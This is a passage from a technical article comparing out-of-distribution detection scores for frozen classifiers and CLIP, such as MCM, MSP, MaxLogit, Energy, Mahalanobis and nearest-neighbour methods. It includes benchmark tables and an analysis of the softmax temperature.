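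The paper also included harder tests. Two of them used ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, which have similar classes, such as a dog in the first and a wolf in the second. Each set served as the known classes in one test and the unknown classes in the other. Another test used Waterbirds, which contains photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, with OOD images that show the same kinds of background without a bird. The table compares the FPR95 of MCM with that of two scores that use training images: MSP after fine-tuning CLIP, and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average features of each known class.

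| Score | ImageNet-10 known, ImageNet-20 unknown | ImageNet-20 known, ImageNet-10 unknown | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 5.00% | 12.91% | 5.87% |
| MSP after fine-tuning | 9.38% | 12.51% | 39.57% |
| Mahalanobis | 78.32% | 43.03% | 2.21% |

MCM was the most consistent of the three, though it had the lowest FPR95 in only one column. On Waterbirds, the Mahalanobis score beat it, and fine-tuning hurt MSP badly, which Ming and colleagues attribute to the training images. In those images the type of bird correlates with the background, so a fine-tuned classifier can learn to rely on the water. The 13.1% AUROC gain on similar classes reported in the paper's abstract is over Mahalanobis in the first column (98.71% against 85.60%). MCM's gain over fine-tuned MSP, which reached 98.31%, was only 0.4 points.

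Ming and colleagues also rebuilt the earlier method that generates names for the unknown classes, using a stronger captioning network and a filter that removes names overlapping with the known ones. With ImageNet-20 as the known classes, MCM beat the rebuilt version on every OOD set.

### Similar classes and unusual kinds of image

MCM did less well in later tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who ran it at its original temperature of 1, with the same size of CLIP model, on near-OOD and far-OOD images. With ImageNet-1k as the known classes, the far-OOD AUROC was 91.33%, close to the 2022 average, but the near-OOD AUROC was only 68.90%. With just 200 ImageNet classes and the same OOD images, the near-OOD AUROC was 84.60%, so the longer class list lowered it by nearly 16 points.

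They also chose known classes from outside the everyday photographs that CLIP handles best. One dataset, PatternNet, contains satellite images of land types such as golf courses and river beds, and another contains textures with names such as "pitted" and "flecked". When the OOD images were other classes from the same dataset, MCM had an AUROC of 71.85% on satellite images and 61.84% on textures. CLIP labelled only 55.76% of the known textures correctly. If the names do not separate the known classes from one another, they are unlikely to separate them from similar unknown ones.

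*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven zero-shot detectors on 17 sets of known classes. Every detector, including MCM, had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. MCM performed close to chance on EuroSAT (satellite images) and Quickdraw (line drawings). Images of the known classes in these sets did not match their own names much better than the other names on the list, so MCM could barely distinguish them from unfamiliar images. On CUB-200, MCM had an FPR95 of 23%, compared with 7.09% in the 2022 experiments. The two studies used different protocols, so the original figures should not be read as properties of the known classes alone.

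### MCM against a classifier trained on the same features

The fairest way to compare class names with labelled images is to keep the image network fixed. Ming and colleagues trained a linear probe on CLIP's image features for ImageNet-1k and computed MSP and Energy from its logits. Energy combines all the logits without converting them to probabilities. The figures for CLIP-B/16 are averages over the four usual OOD sets.

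| Score | Source of the class vectors | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP on the linear probe | Labelled images | 59.89% | 82.04% |
| MCM | Class names | 42.74% | 90.77% |
| Energy on the linear probe | Labelled images | 35.92% | 92.26% |

MCM beat MSP on a trained probe by 17 points of FPR95, but it lost to Energy on the same probe on all four OOD sets. The order was the same with CLIP-L/14, where FPR95 was 53.71% for MSP, 38.17% for MCM and 29.42% for Energy. The probe therefore did poorly with MSP because of the score, not because of training on labelled images. The paper's introduction describes MCM as "outperforming methods that require training", which is true of several methods in its comparison but not of Energy.

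One of the methods MCM outperformed was MOS, which Huang and Li had built on a different fine-tuned network, but only the larger CLIP model beat MOS on both AUROC and FPR95. With CLIP-B/16, MCM had a higher AUROC than MOS (90.77% against 90.11%) but a worse FPR95 (42.74% against 39.97%; lower is better).

Labels also improve classification. The linear probe on CLIP-L/14 classified 84.12% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 73.28% for class names alone. In the zero-shot case, even a detector that accepted every ID image would leave more than a quarter of them mislabelled. A few labelled images can help with both tasks. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, adapted CLIP with a few images per class and found that MCM remained a consistently good score. Prompt learning, which trains the prompts instead of having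 a person write them, gave better OOD detection than the zero-shot version.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues repeated the comparison between a linear probe and class names on more datasets. They scored both by the maximum softmax value, using CLIP's learned temperature of 0.01 for the class names. All figures are AUROC with CLIP ViT-B/16, the same model size as before.

| Known classes | OOD images | Linear probe | Class names |
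|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | NINCO | 76.92% | 75.06% |
| ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist | 89.07% | 88.54% |
| ImageNet-1k with altered images | NINCO | 60.40% | 66.17% |
| ImageNet-1k with altered images | iNaturalist | 74.91% | 81.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 79.90% | 73.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.30% | 82.19% |
| Satellite images | Other land types | 96.32% | 72.50% |
| Textures | Other textures | 80.74% | 59.63% |

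The probe was far better on satellite images and textures, where CLIP's text vectors fit the classes poorly and a few labelled images per class make up for it. Class names did better on the altered images from the full-spectrum version of OpenOOD v1.5. The probe had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and its classification accuracy fell by 12.7 points on the wider test set, compared with 7.8 points for class names. Labelling mistakes don't affect class names, but the probe still did slightly better when about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training labels were wrong. Its AUROC against CIFAR-10 fell to 74.55%, compared with 73.99% for class names.

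In the 2025 study, MCM and MSP on the probe were almost level on the standard ImageNet test, whereas MCM had a clear lead in 2022. On iNaturalist, the two studies nearly agree on the AUROC of MSP on the probe (88.63% in 2022 and 89.07% in 2025), but they differ on MCM with class names (94.61% in 2022 and 88.54% in 2025). The prompts and test splits differed slightly, but the most obvious change is the temperature, which was 1 in the earlier study and 0.01 in the later one. Much of MCM's advantage over trained MSP on these images therefore seems to come from the high temperature and not from the class names alone.

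## What does the softmax add to the image-text similarities, and what does it discard?

A simpler detector than MCM skips the softmax and uses the highest image-text similarity as the score. This score, usually called MaxLogit, has no temperature to set. Ming and colleagues compared it with MCM on the same CLIP-B/16 model and four OOD sets of plants, scenes and textures. The table gives the average FPR95.

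| Known classes | Highest similarity | MCM at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford-Cars | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Oxford-Pet | 0.14% | 1.70% |
| Food-101 | 2.37% | 1.86% |
| ImageNet-10 | 2.22% | 0.33% |
| ImageNet-20 | 13.93% | 2.60% |
| ImageNet-1k | 69.08% | 42.74% |

On ImageNet-1k, the softmax lowered FPR95 by 26 points and raised the AUROC from 83.59% to 90.77%. FPR95 fell on all four OOD sets, by 19 points on Places and 31 on iNaturalist. The softmax made almost no difference for cars and pets, though the maximum similarity without softmax was slightly better for pets. Ming and Li found a similar split a year later. On Caltech-101, which has varied object classes, the softmax reduced FPR95 from 37.96% to 15.28%, but on pets it raised FPR95 from 0.07% to 3.02%. The softmax seems to help when the classes are varied, and to have no effect or do slight harm when they are all of one kind.

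Ming and colleagues also tried scoring ImageNet-1k images by the gap between the highest and second-highest similarity. This gave an FPR95 of 89.19%, far worse than the plain maximum. The benefit of MCM therefore doesn't come from comparing the best match with the second-best.

### A proof that the softmax helps

The 2022 paper includes a theorem stating when MCM accepts no more OOD images than the plain maximum does. It rests on an assumption about unfamiliar images. Call an image's highest similarity s_max and its second-highest s_second. The assumption is that some number δ exists such that, for practically every OOD image,

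average of (s_second − sᵢ) < δ,

where the average runs over the K − 1 names other than the best match. In words, once the best match is set aside, an unfamiliar image is about equally similar to all the remaining names.

Let λ be the threshold for MCM and λ₀ the threshold for the plain maximum. Theorem 3.1 states that if the temperature τ is greater than

T = λ(K − 1)(λ₀ + δ − s_second) / (Kλ − 1),

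then the false positive rate of MCM is no higher than that of the plain maximum. The proof shows that the plain maximum accepts every OOD image that MCM accepts:

1. Let gᵢ = s_max − sᵢ be the gap between the best match and name i. MCM accepts the image if the sum of exp(−gᵢ/τ) over all K names is less than 1/λ.
2. Since exp(x) is never less than 1 + x, that sum is at least K − (sum of gᵢ)/τ. An accepted image must therefore have gaps that add up to more than τ(K − 1/λ).
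3. Each gap consists of s_max − s_second plus s_second − sᵢ. By the assumption, the second part averages less than δ, so the gaps add up to less than (K − 1)(s_max − s_second + δ).
4. Combining the two bounds gives s_max > s_second − δ + τ(K − 1/λ)/(K − 1). If τ is greater than T, the right-hand side is greater than λ₀, so the plain maximum accepts the image too.

Ming and colleagues checked the condition with 100 ImageNet classes as known and iNaturalist plants as OOD. From plots of the scores, they estimated λ₀ at 0.26, δ at 0.03, s_second at 0.23 and λ at 0.011. This gives

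T = 0.011 × 99 × 0.06 / (1.1 − 1) ≈ 0.65,

which is below the temperature of 1 that they used. In the experiment itself, the softmax lowered FPR95 by 22.6 points.

The check is fragile because the denominator, Kλ − 1, is the difference between two nearly equal numbers. If λ is 0.0105 and everything else stays the same, the denominator halves to 0.05, T rises to about 1.25, and the guarantee no longer covers a temperature of 1. It covers that temperature only if λ is above about 0.0106. An estimate of 0.011, rounded to three decimal places, could be anything from 0.0105 to 0.0115, so it is too imprecise to show whether the condition holds.

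The theorem also treats s_second as a constant, although it varies between images. If s_second were 0.19 instead of 0.23, T would be 1.09. A similarity of 0.19 would not be unusual, since Ming and colleagues report that CLIP's similarities mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the softmax may not hurt even when they fail. But they cannot always hold at a temperature of 1, because on Oxford-Pet MCM accepted more OOD images than the plain maximum, which the theorem rules out when its conditions hold.

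### Best match minus average match

A short approximation explains the effect of the softmax more directly. As with MSP, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by the largest exponential gives MCM = 1 / (sum of exp(−gᵢ/τ)). When the gaps are small compared with the temperature, exp(−gᵢ/τ) is close to 1 − gᵢ/τ. The average of the gaps over all K names is s_max − s_mean, where s_mean is the image's average similarity. The sum is therefore about K[1 − (s_max − s_mean)/τ], and

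MCM ≈ 1/K + (s_max − s_mean)/(Kτ).

De la Jara and colleagues published this result in 2026. The error is on the order of (R/τ)², where R is the range of the similarities, so the approximation works well for CLIP at a temperature of 1. In the earlier example with 100 names, the listed object had a similarity of 0.30 with its own name and 0.20 with each of the others. Its average similarity is 0.201, so the approximation gives a score of 0.01099, compared with an exact score of 0.01104. For the unlisted object, the approximate and exact scores both round to 0.01030.

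Because K and τ are the same for every image, only s_max − s_mean affects the ranking. De la Jara and colleagues call this difference the sharpness and s_max the level. They report that replacing MCM with sharpness changed FPR95 by less than 0.2 points on their main benchmarks.

The approximation also explains why the exact temperature hardly matters once it is high enough. Ming and colleagues found similar performance at temperatures from 0.5 to 100. They described the softmax as a way to "magnify the difference" between known and unfamiliar images, but at a temperature of 1 it shrinks that difference, turning similarities of 0.30 and 0.23 into scores of 0.01104 and 0.01030. The softmax helps because it subtracts the average similarity. As with MSP, the score depends only on the gaps between similarities, so their overall level is lost at every temperature.

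The theorem looks weaker in this light. Let m be the sharpness that 95% of ID images exceed. The MCM threshold is then about 1/K + m/(Kτ), so Kλ − 1 is about m/τ, and the condition τ > T becomes roughly

m > λ₀ + δ − s_second.

The condition no longer depends on the temperature. A user can't always satisfy it by raising the temperature, although the theorem's wording suggests so, because that also lowers λ and raises T. In the check with 100 ImageNet classes, the condition holds because 0.10 is greater than 0.06. With a threshold of 0.0105, the first value is only 0.05, so the condition fails, and raising the temperature would not change that.

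*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves a similar theorem about its own score, LogitGap, which is the average gap between the highest logit and the others. Under this theorem, LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's if MCM's temperature is above 2(K − 1), which is 198 for 100 classes and 1,998 for 1,000. At such temperatures the two scores rank images in almost the same order, because LogitGap is exactly K/(K − 1) times the sharpness. Adding a constant to every logit leaves LogitGap unchanged, so it ignores absolute magnitudes too, although the paper criticizes the softmax for this. The paper's reported gains come from versions of LogitGap that average over only the highest-ranked classes.

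### When the average is worth keeping

Subtracting the average helps only if the average says little about whether an image belongs to the known classes. The Energy score shows how much it says. Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. Writing each similarity as s_mean + dᵢ, where the deviations dᵢ add up to zero, De la Jara and colleagues obtain

Energy ≈ log K + s_mean + (variance of the similarities)/2.

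The first term is the same for every image, and the last is tiny at a temperature of 1. For the listed object in the example, s_mean is 0.201 and half the variance is 0.00005. Energy therefore keeps the average match rather than the best one, which is a more exact description than De la Jara and colleagues' statement that it keeps the level. Energy on a linear probe, which beat MCM in the 2022 comparison, behaves differently because a trained classifier's logits usually lie much further apart, so the largest exponentials dominate the sum.

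With CLIP's similarities, MaxLogit therefore measures the best match, Energy measures the average match, and MCM measures the difference between them. The table shows each method's AUROC in the 2026 study, which used CLIP-B/16 and scored every image in the test sets.

| Known classes | Best match (MaxLogit) | Average match (Energy) | Difference (MCM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 76.9% | 41.2% | 81.9% |
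| Caltech-101 | 88.3% | 49.1% | 91.1% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 98.7% | 93.7% | 94.1% |
| Oxford Pets | 99.9% | 95.0% | 98.4% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 69.3% | 95.9% | 20.2% |

Every name on the CUB-200 list is a bird, so a photograph of any bird is fairly similar to all 200 names, while a photograph of a sofa is similar to none. The average similarity is therefore already a good detector, but MCM subtracts it. Suppose a bird photograph has a similarity of 0.32 with its own species, its best match, and 0.26 on average, while a sofa photograph has a best match of 0.20 and an average of 0.14. The best match exceeds the average by 0.06 in both cases, so MCM can hardly tell them apart, although the bird's similarities are much higher. On a sample of the images, De la Jara and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 23% for MCM and 2% for MaxLogit; with all the images, the figures were 26.1% and 3.0%.

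The OOD images in this test came from general photo collections, not from unlisted bird species. The level of the similarities distinguishes birds from other things, but an unlisted bird would also be similar to all the bird names, so MaxLogit's 2% does not measure its error rate for new species.

The ranking reverses on ImageNet-1k, where FPR95 was 60.7% for MCM and 75.7% for MaxLogit. This is because the class names cover so many subjects that the average match carries little useful information. The average alone had an AUROC of 41.2%, which is below chance, so OOD images tended to have a slightly higher average than ID images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* found the same pattern with 100 ImageNet classes as ID and iNaturalist plants as OOD. The ID images had a higher best match and lower similarities to the other names. Suppose a listed mug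 and an unlisted object both have a best match of 0.28, with averages of 0.16 and 0.20. MaxLogit scores them equally, but subtracting the average from the best match gives a sharpness of 0.12 for the mug and 0.08 for the other object.

That advantage also depends on the OOD images. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* also compared the two scores on NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD, three sets of images chosen to be difficult for ImageNet models. With ImageNet-1k as the known classes, the average FPR95 was 78.83% for MCM and 77.47% for MaxLogit. With 100 ImageNet classes, the averages were 49.94% and 46.68%. The two scores had nearly equal AUROC in both cases. An OOD image that closely resembles one known class probably matches that class much better than the others, just as a known image does, which would make it harder for MCM to detect than a plant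 or landscape.

On EuroSAT, ordinary photographs often matched one class name more distinctly than the known satellite images did, so MCM ranked most pairs of a satellite image and a photograph in the wrong order. The average similarity to all the class names, used alone, reached an AUROC of 95.9%.

### The number of class names

De la Jara and colleagues found that MaxLogit fell further behind MCM as the list of class names grew. They drew eight random subsets of ImageNet's classes at each size and tested the scores on a fixed collection of images. In the 2022 results, the softmax also helped more with longer lists, lowering FPR95 by 2 points for ImageNet-10, 11 for ImageNet-20 and 26 for ImageNet-1k.

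This is probably because a longer list gives an unfamiliar image more chances to resemble one of the names by accident. Suppose known images have a similarity of about 0.30 with their own name at any list length, while an unfamiliar image's best match rises from 0.23 with ten names to 0.27 with a thousand. Suppose also that some images are up to 0.03 more or less similar to all text than others. With ten names, this variation is usually too small to reverse the order of a known and an unfamiliar image. With a thousand names, the variation often reverses their order under MaxLogit. It doesn't affect MCM, because an offset shared by all the names cancels in the softmax.

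Which class names are on the list can matter more than how many there are. De la Jara and colleagues tested CUB-200 and the 200-class version of ImageNet, which have the same number of names, against the same OOD collections. MaxLogit had a lower FPR95 than MCM for CUB-200 (3.0% versus 26.1%) but a higher one for the ImageNet classes (44.8% versus 34.8%).

### Two temperatures under similar names

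All of this describes MCM at a temperature of 1 or higher. The approximation fails at CLIP's temperature of 0.01, because typical gaps between similarities are several times larger than that. A name whose similarity is 0.05 below the best match's adds exp(−5), or 0.7%, as much to the denominator as the best match does, while a name 0.01 below adds 37%. The score then depends almost entirely on the names with similarities closest to the best match's, which is why the laptop photograph in the earlier example scored so low.

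As noted earlier, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* calls the version at 0.01 "MCM", while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues call it "MSP". Other papers also differ:

- *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) runs MCM at its original temperature of 1. So does *FA* (2025), a method that trains CLIP's prompts, but it adds terms for a further set of prompts to the denominator.
- Ming and Li treat the temperature of MCM as adjustable and use "MSP" for the version with CLIP's default value.
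- De la Jara and colleagues list MSP at CLIP's own scale and MCM as separate detectors in their tables, but one of their figure captions equates them.
- *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* treats the two as equivalent computations and analyses only one.

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) lets MCM's temperature vary by dataset and contrasts MCM with "naive" MSP "without temperature". Taken literally, a softmax over cosine similarities without a temperature has a temperature of 1, which is MCM's original default.

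The reported temperature can also mislead. CLIP's software multiplies the similarities by 100, which is the same as dividing them by 0.01. Ming and Li, like Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, give the temperature as 100. In the 2022 paper, a temperature of 100 means dividing by 100, which produces an almost flat distribution. The 2023 paper's formula also divides by the temperature, so a reader who uses the paper's value of 100 in it gets the high-temperature score instead of the one the paper calls MSP.

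The choice can change the results by more than the differences between many competing methods. These are the FPR95 figures from the 2026 study for the same frozen CLIP-B/16 model at the two settings:

| Known classes | CLIP's own temperature, 0.01 ("MSP") | High temperature ("MCM") |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 79.0% | 26.1% |
| Oxford Pets | 37.8% | 7.5% |
| Food-101 | 20.8% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet-1k | 66.4% | 60.7% |
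| Caltech-101 | 32.6% | 37.5% |

The difference is largest for birds, presumably because a photograph of one species is often nearly as similar to the names of several other species as to its own. At a temperature of 0.01, these near matches lower the score of a bird that the detector should accept. The higher temperature is not better on Caltech-101.

The gap remains after training. Ming and Li adapted CLIP to Caltech-101 with CoOp, a prompt-learning method. With CLIP-B/32, the average FPR95 was 26.40% for the low-temperature softmax, which they call MSP, 17.13% for the plain maximum and 6.17% for MCM. With CLIP's ResNet-50, the figures were 36.67%, 12.65% and 14.67%, so the plain maximum slightly outperformed MCM. Comparing the plain maximum with only the low-temperature version would have suggested that the softmax was harmful on both networks. On ImageNet-1k, MCM's lead over the plain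 maximum was 7.44 points after prompt training, compared with 26 points in the zero-shot experiment.

A high temperature can be the wrong choice for a related score. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced NegLabel, which adds many words outside the known classes and measures how much of the softmax probability goes to the known names. NegLabel worked best at a temperature of 0.01. Its average FPR95 was 25.49% at 0.004 but 58.95% at 1.58. By the same approximation, the total probability of the known names at a high temperature depends on their average similarity compared with the average over all words, so a single strong match to one known class has very little effect, which may explain the worse result.

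## What other scores can be computed from a frozen classifier?

MSP keeps very little of what a classifier computes. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the final layer turns a feature vector f of 2,048 numbers into 1,000 logits, and MSP reduces these to a single probability. Other post-hoc scores use information from the earlier stages.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest alternative is the highest logit,

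MaxLogit(x) = max z_k.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed MaxLogit for classifiers with hundreds of classes or more. Many ImageNet classes look alike, so MSP can be low for a familiar object, as it was for the laptop photograph earlier. The highest logit does not fall when a similar class also has a high logit. MaxLogit also suits classifiers that score each class separately, which are used when one photograph can show several things, such as a person and a bicycle. These classifiers have no softmax, so MSP does not naturally apply to them.

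Energy combines all the logits:

Energy(x) = log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy with the opposite sign, but use the version above as the score so that known images rank higher. It is a smoothed maximum, never below the highest logit and never more than log K above it, which is 6.9 for 1,000 classes. Taking the logarithm of the MSP formula gives

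log MSP = MaxLogit − Energy.

Both terms on the right tend to be higher for known images, so the subtraction cancels much of the difference between them and unknown ones. Liu and colleagues show this with a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number, which had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but Energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. By the same identity, if two images have equal top logits, the one with the lower MSP gets the higher Energy score, because a strong match to another class also raises the score.

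Liu and colleagues also interpret exp(Energy) as proportional to the probability density of the image, so a low Energy score would mean a rare image. However, ordinary training does not determine this density. The loss for an image of class y is Energy − z_y, so adding any number to all the image's logits shifts Energy by that number but leaves the loss unchanged.

In practice, the average logit is less arbitrary than this suggests. The loss gradients for the K logits add up to zero, so training has little direct effect on the average logit. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that average logits are often similar for ID and OOD images. If so, MaxLogit ranks images in much the same order as the gap between the highest and average logit. But for CLIP, the average similarity can differ greatly between ID and OOD images.

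GEN, short for generalized entropy, uses the softmax probabilities but not just the largest. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, define it as

GEN(x) = −sum of p_k^γ · (1 − p_k)^γ,

where the sum runs over the M most probable classes. Their defaults for ImageNet are γ = 0.1 and M = 100. The sum is zero if one class has all the probability, and with so small an exponent even tiny probabilities matter. A class with a probability of 0.1 adds 0.79, one with 0.001 adds 0.50, and one with a ten-billionth still adds 0.1. Training pushes the prediction for a known image towards 100% for a single class, so GEN treats small departures from that as a warning sign. The limit M keeps random variation among hundreds of tiny probabilities from dominating the sum. GEN works even if a commercial classifier reveals only its probabilities.

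ODIN applies a high temperature and also alters the image. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, describe this procedure:

1. Compute the largest softmax value S at temperature T, and the gradient of log S with respect to every pixel.
2. Move each pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises S: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x)).
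3. Run x̃ through the network and use its largest softmax value at temperature T as the score.

To a first approximation, changing the image raises log S by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Known images tend to have larger gradients, so their scores rise more. Calculating the gradient takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, and x̃ needs another forward pass, which accounts for the 300% extra computation mentioned earlier.

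Liang and colleagues explain the high temperature with a more detailed version of the approximation given earlier for MCM. At large T, the ranking depends on

U₁ − U₂/(2T),

where U₁ is the average gap between the top logit and the others, and U₂ is the average squared gap. Known images tend to have a larger U₁, which raises the score. But among images with the same U₁, known ones also tend to have a larger U₂, which lowers it. A high temperature nearly removes the second term. Performance changed little above T = 100.

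### Logits on which the scores disagree

Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks gives one image the logits 10, 9 and 0, and another the logits 4, 0 and 0.

| Score | Logits 10, 9, 0 | Logits 4, 0, 0 | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.731 | 0.965 | 4, 0, 0 |
| GEN (γ = 0.1, all three classes) | −2.056 | −2.047 | 4, 0, 0 |
| MaxLogit | 10 | 4 | 10, 9, 0 |
| Energy | 10.31 | 4.04 | 10, 9, 0 |
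| Softmax at T = 1,000, image unaltered | 0.3346 | 0.3342 | 10, 9, 0 |

MaxLogit and MSP can rank two images differently even after each image's average logit is subtracted. The highest logits are then 3.67 and 2.67, so MaxLogit still ranks the image with logits 10, 9 and 0 higher. MSP ranks the other image higher because it depends mainly on the gap between the highest logit and the next highest, which is 1 for the first image and 4 for the second. The average gap between the highest logit and the others is larger for the first image, at 5.5 compared with 4. As the temperature rises, the softmax ranking reverses at about T = 6, and the first image then scores higher.

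Liang and colleagues found both patterns in a network trained on CIFAR-10. A photo of a dog had its highest logit for "dog", a similar logit for "cat" and much lower ones for vehicles. An unfamiliar image from TinyImageNet, a collection of small ImageNet pictures, had one high logit and the rest close together. For a pair like this, MSP ranks the unfamiliar image higher, while MaxLogit and Energy rank the dog higher.

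However, these patterns do not prove which image is known. A fox might resemble both dogs and cats and produce logits of 10, 9 and 0, while a dog half hidden by fog might produce 4, 0 and 0. MSP would then correctly rank the dog above the fox. Its ranking is also right for failure detection if the probabilities are roughly calibrated, because the chance of a wrong label is 27% for logits of 10, 9 and 0 and 3.5% for 4, 0 and 0.

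### Distances between features

An unfamiliar image can lie far from a classifier's decision boundaries, and so receive a high MSP, without lying near any of the training images. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the known classes directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute it as follows:

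1. Run the training images through the network and average the feature vectors of each class c to get its mean μ_c.
2. Compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how the features vary around their class means.
3. For a new image, compute d_c = (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c) for every class and use −min d_c as the score.

The inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count more in directions where training images vary little. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 1 adds 0.25 to the distance in a direction with variance 4, but 25 in a direction with variance 0.04.

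This distance would be a natural choice if the features of each class followed a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a softmax classifier may be Gaussian, because class probabilities would have exactly the softmax form under these conditions. But other distributions can also produce softmax probabilities, so the softmax form doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian.

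The original Mahalanobis method could also alter the image, as ODIN does, and combine distances from several layers. Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++* that researchers now use only the features just before the logits.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) tested a version of the Mahalanobis score with a single mean and covariance for all training images. This version detected OOD images about as well as the class-by-class version, which suggests that the score does not depend on how confidently the network classifies an image.

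Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, subtract this same overall distance. Their relative Mahalanobis score is

−min (d_c − d₀),

where d₀ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. Up to constants, this compares how probable the features are under the best class with how probable they are under the training set as a whole. If an image is unusual in a way unrelated to its class, both distances rise by about the same amount and the effect cancels.

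Ren and colleagues examined the features of a CIFAR-100 classifier, with CIFAR-10 images as near-OOD. The 120 directions with the most variance separated known from unfamiliar images. In the remaining directions, distances were similar for both groups but made up much of the total distance. Subtracting d₀ nearly removed that contribution and raised the AUROC from 74.98% to 81.08%. The correction could be less suitable for far-OOD images, since d₀ itself can help detect them.

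Müller and Hein found a different problem. The distance depends on the length of the feature vector. On SwinV2, a vision transformer, images with short feature vectors appeared close to the known classes whether or not they belonged to them. Single-colour images, for example, often produce weak features, and therefore short vectors, so they can be mistaken for known ones. Weak features help MSP detect unfamiliar images, as described earlier, but they can cause the Mahalanobis score to miss them.

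Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length, f/‖f‖, before computing the means, covariance and distances. This also makes the assumption of a shared covariance more realistic for some networks. A measure of how far each class's variance departs from the shared one fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2. It stayed at 0.05 for a differently trained vision transformer whose feature lengths already varied little. Müller and Hein apply the same normalisation to the relative version.

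The nearest-neighbour score avoids the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of each class statistically and found that they were not normally distributed. Their method stores the length-normalised feature vector of every training image and uses

−‖f/‖f‖ − n_k‖,

where n_k is the k-th closest stored vector. Using k greater than 1 prevents a single odd training image from making an unfamiliar one look known. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. They found that the distance works poorly without normalisation, and that it benefits from contrastive training, which draws images of the same class together.

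The two distance methods need very different amounts of storage. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the class means and covariance matrix take up about 25 megabytes in 32-bit numbers. The nearest-neighbour method stores 2,048 numbers for each of 1.28 million images, which takes up the 10.5 gigabytes mentioned earlier.

### Adding a class for "none of these"

ViM, or virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. As Liu, Lochman and Zach describe it, the method first finds the principal directions of the training features, which account for most of their variation. For a new image, it measures the length r of the part of the feature vector that lies outside these directions. An unusual image may have a large r even if its logits look normal. A constant α, computed from the training set, scales r to the size of a typical top logit. The score is

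ViM(x) = Energy(x) − α·r.

This amounts to adding an extra class with the logit α·r to the softmax. The extra class serves as the "none of these" option that the softmax otherwise lacks, and it requires no training on unfamiliar images. Its probability is 1/[1 + exp(Energy − α·r)], which falls as the ViM score rises. For the logits 5, 2 and 1, Energy is 5.07, so the extra class gets a probability of 11% if α·r is 3 and 72% if α·r is 6.

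### Altering the activations first

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the features, recompute the logits and then usually apply Energy. The network's weights stay the same.

ReAct caps each feature at a value b, f̃ = min(f, b), because unfamiliar images can produce abnormally strong activations. Suppose a feature rarely exceeds 2 on training images, but an unfamiliar image raises it to 20. If the feature's weight for "cat" is 0.5, it adds 10 to the cat logit without the cap, but only 1 with a cap of 2. Liu, Lochman and Zach set b so that 99.9% of training activations lie below it. They also tested a version that sets the cap from the image's own activations, so it needs no training data.

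ASH sets the weaker activations of an image to zero and rescales the rest, which Krumpl and colleagues describe as reducing the influence of irrelevant neurons. SCALE rescales the activations without setting any to zero. In ASH's common "S" version and in SCALE, the factor is

r = exp(sum of all activations / sum of the strongest activations),

where a chosen percentile decides which activations count as strongest. The factor is larger when activation is spread over many features than when a few dominate. Multiplying the features by r multiplies the logits by r too, apart from the constants that the final layer adds. SCALE therefore acts much like a softmax temperature that differs from image to image.

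Some detectors also use earlier layers. In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) train a small separate network to predict how an image's features change from one layer to the next. A large prediction error is a sign that the image is unfamiliar, so they add the error to a final-layer score such as Mahalanobis++. The classifier stays frozen, and the extra network learns only from ID images.

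### What each score requires

The table lists what each score needs beyond one ordinary forward pass and a threshold.

| Score | From the training set | Extra work per image | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Nothing | None | None |
| MaxLogit | Nothing | Negligible | None |
| Energy | Nothing | Negligible | None at temperature 1 |
| GEN | Nothing | Negligible | γ and M |
| ODIN | Nothing | Gradient and second forward pass | T and ε |
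| Mahalanobis | Class means and covariance matrix | Distance to each class | None for the last layer |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus overall mean and covariance | One more distance | None |
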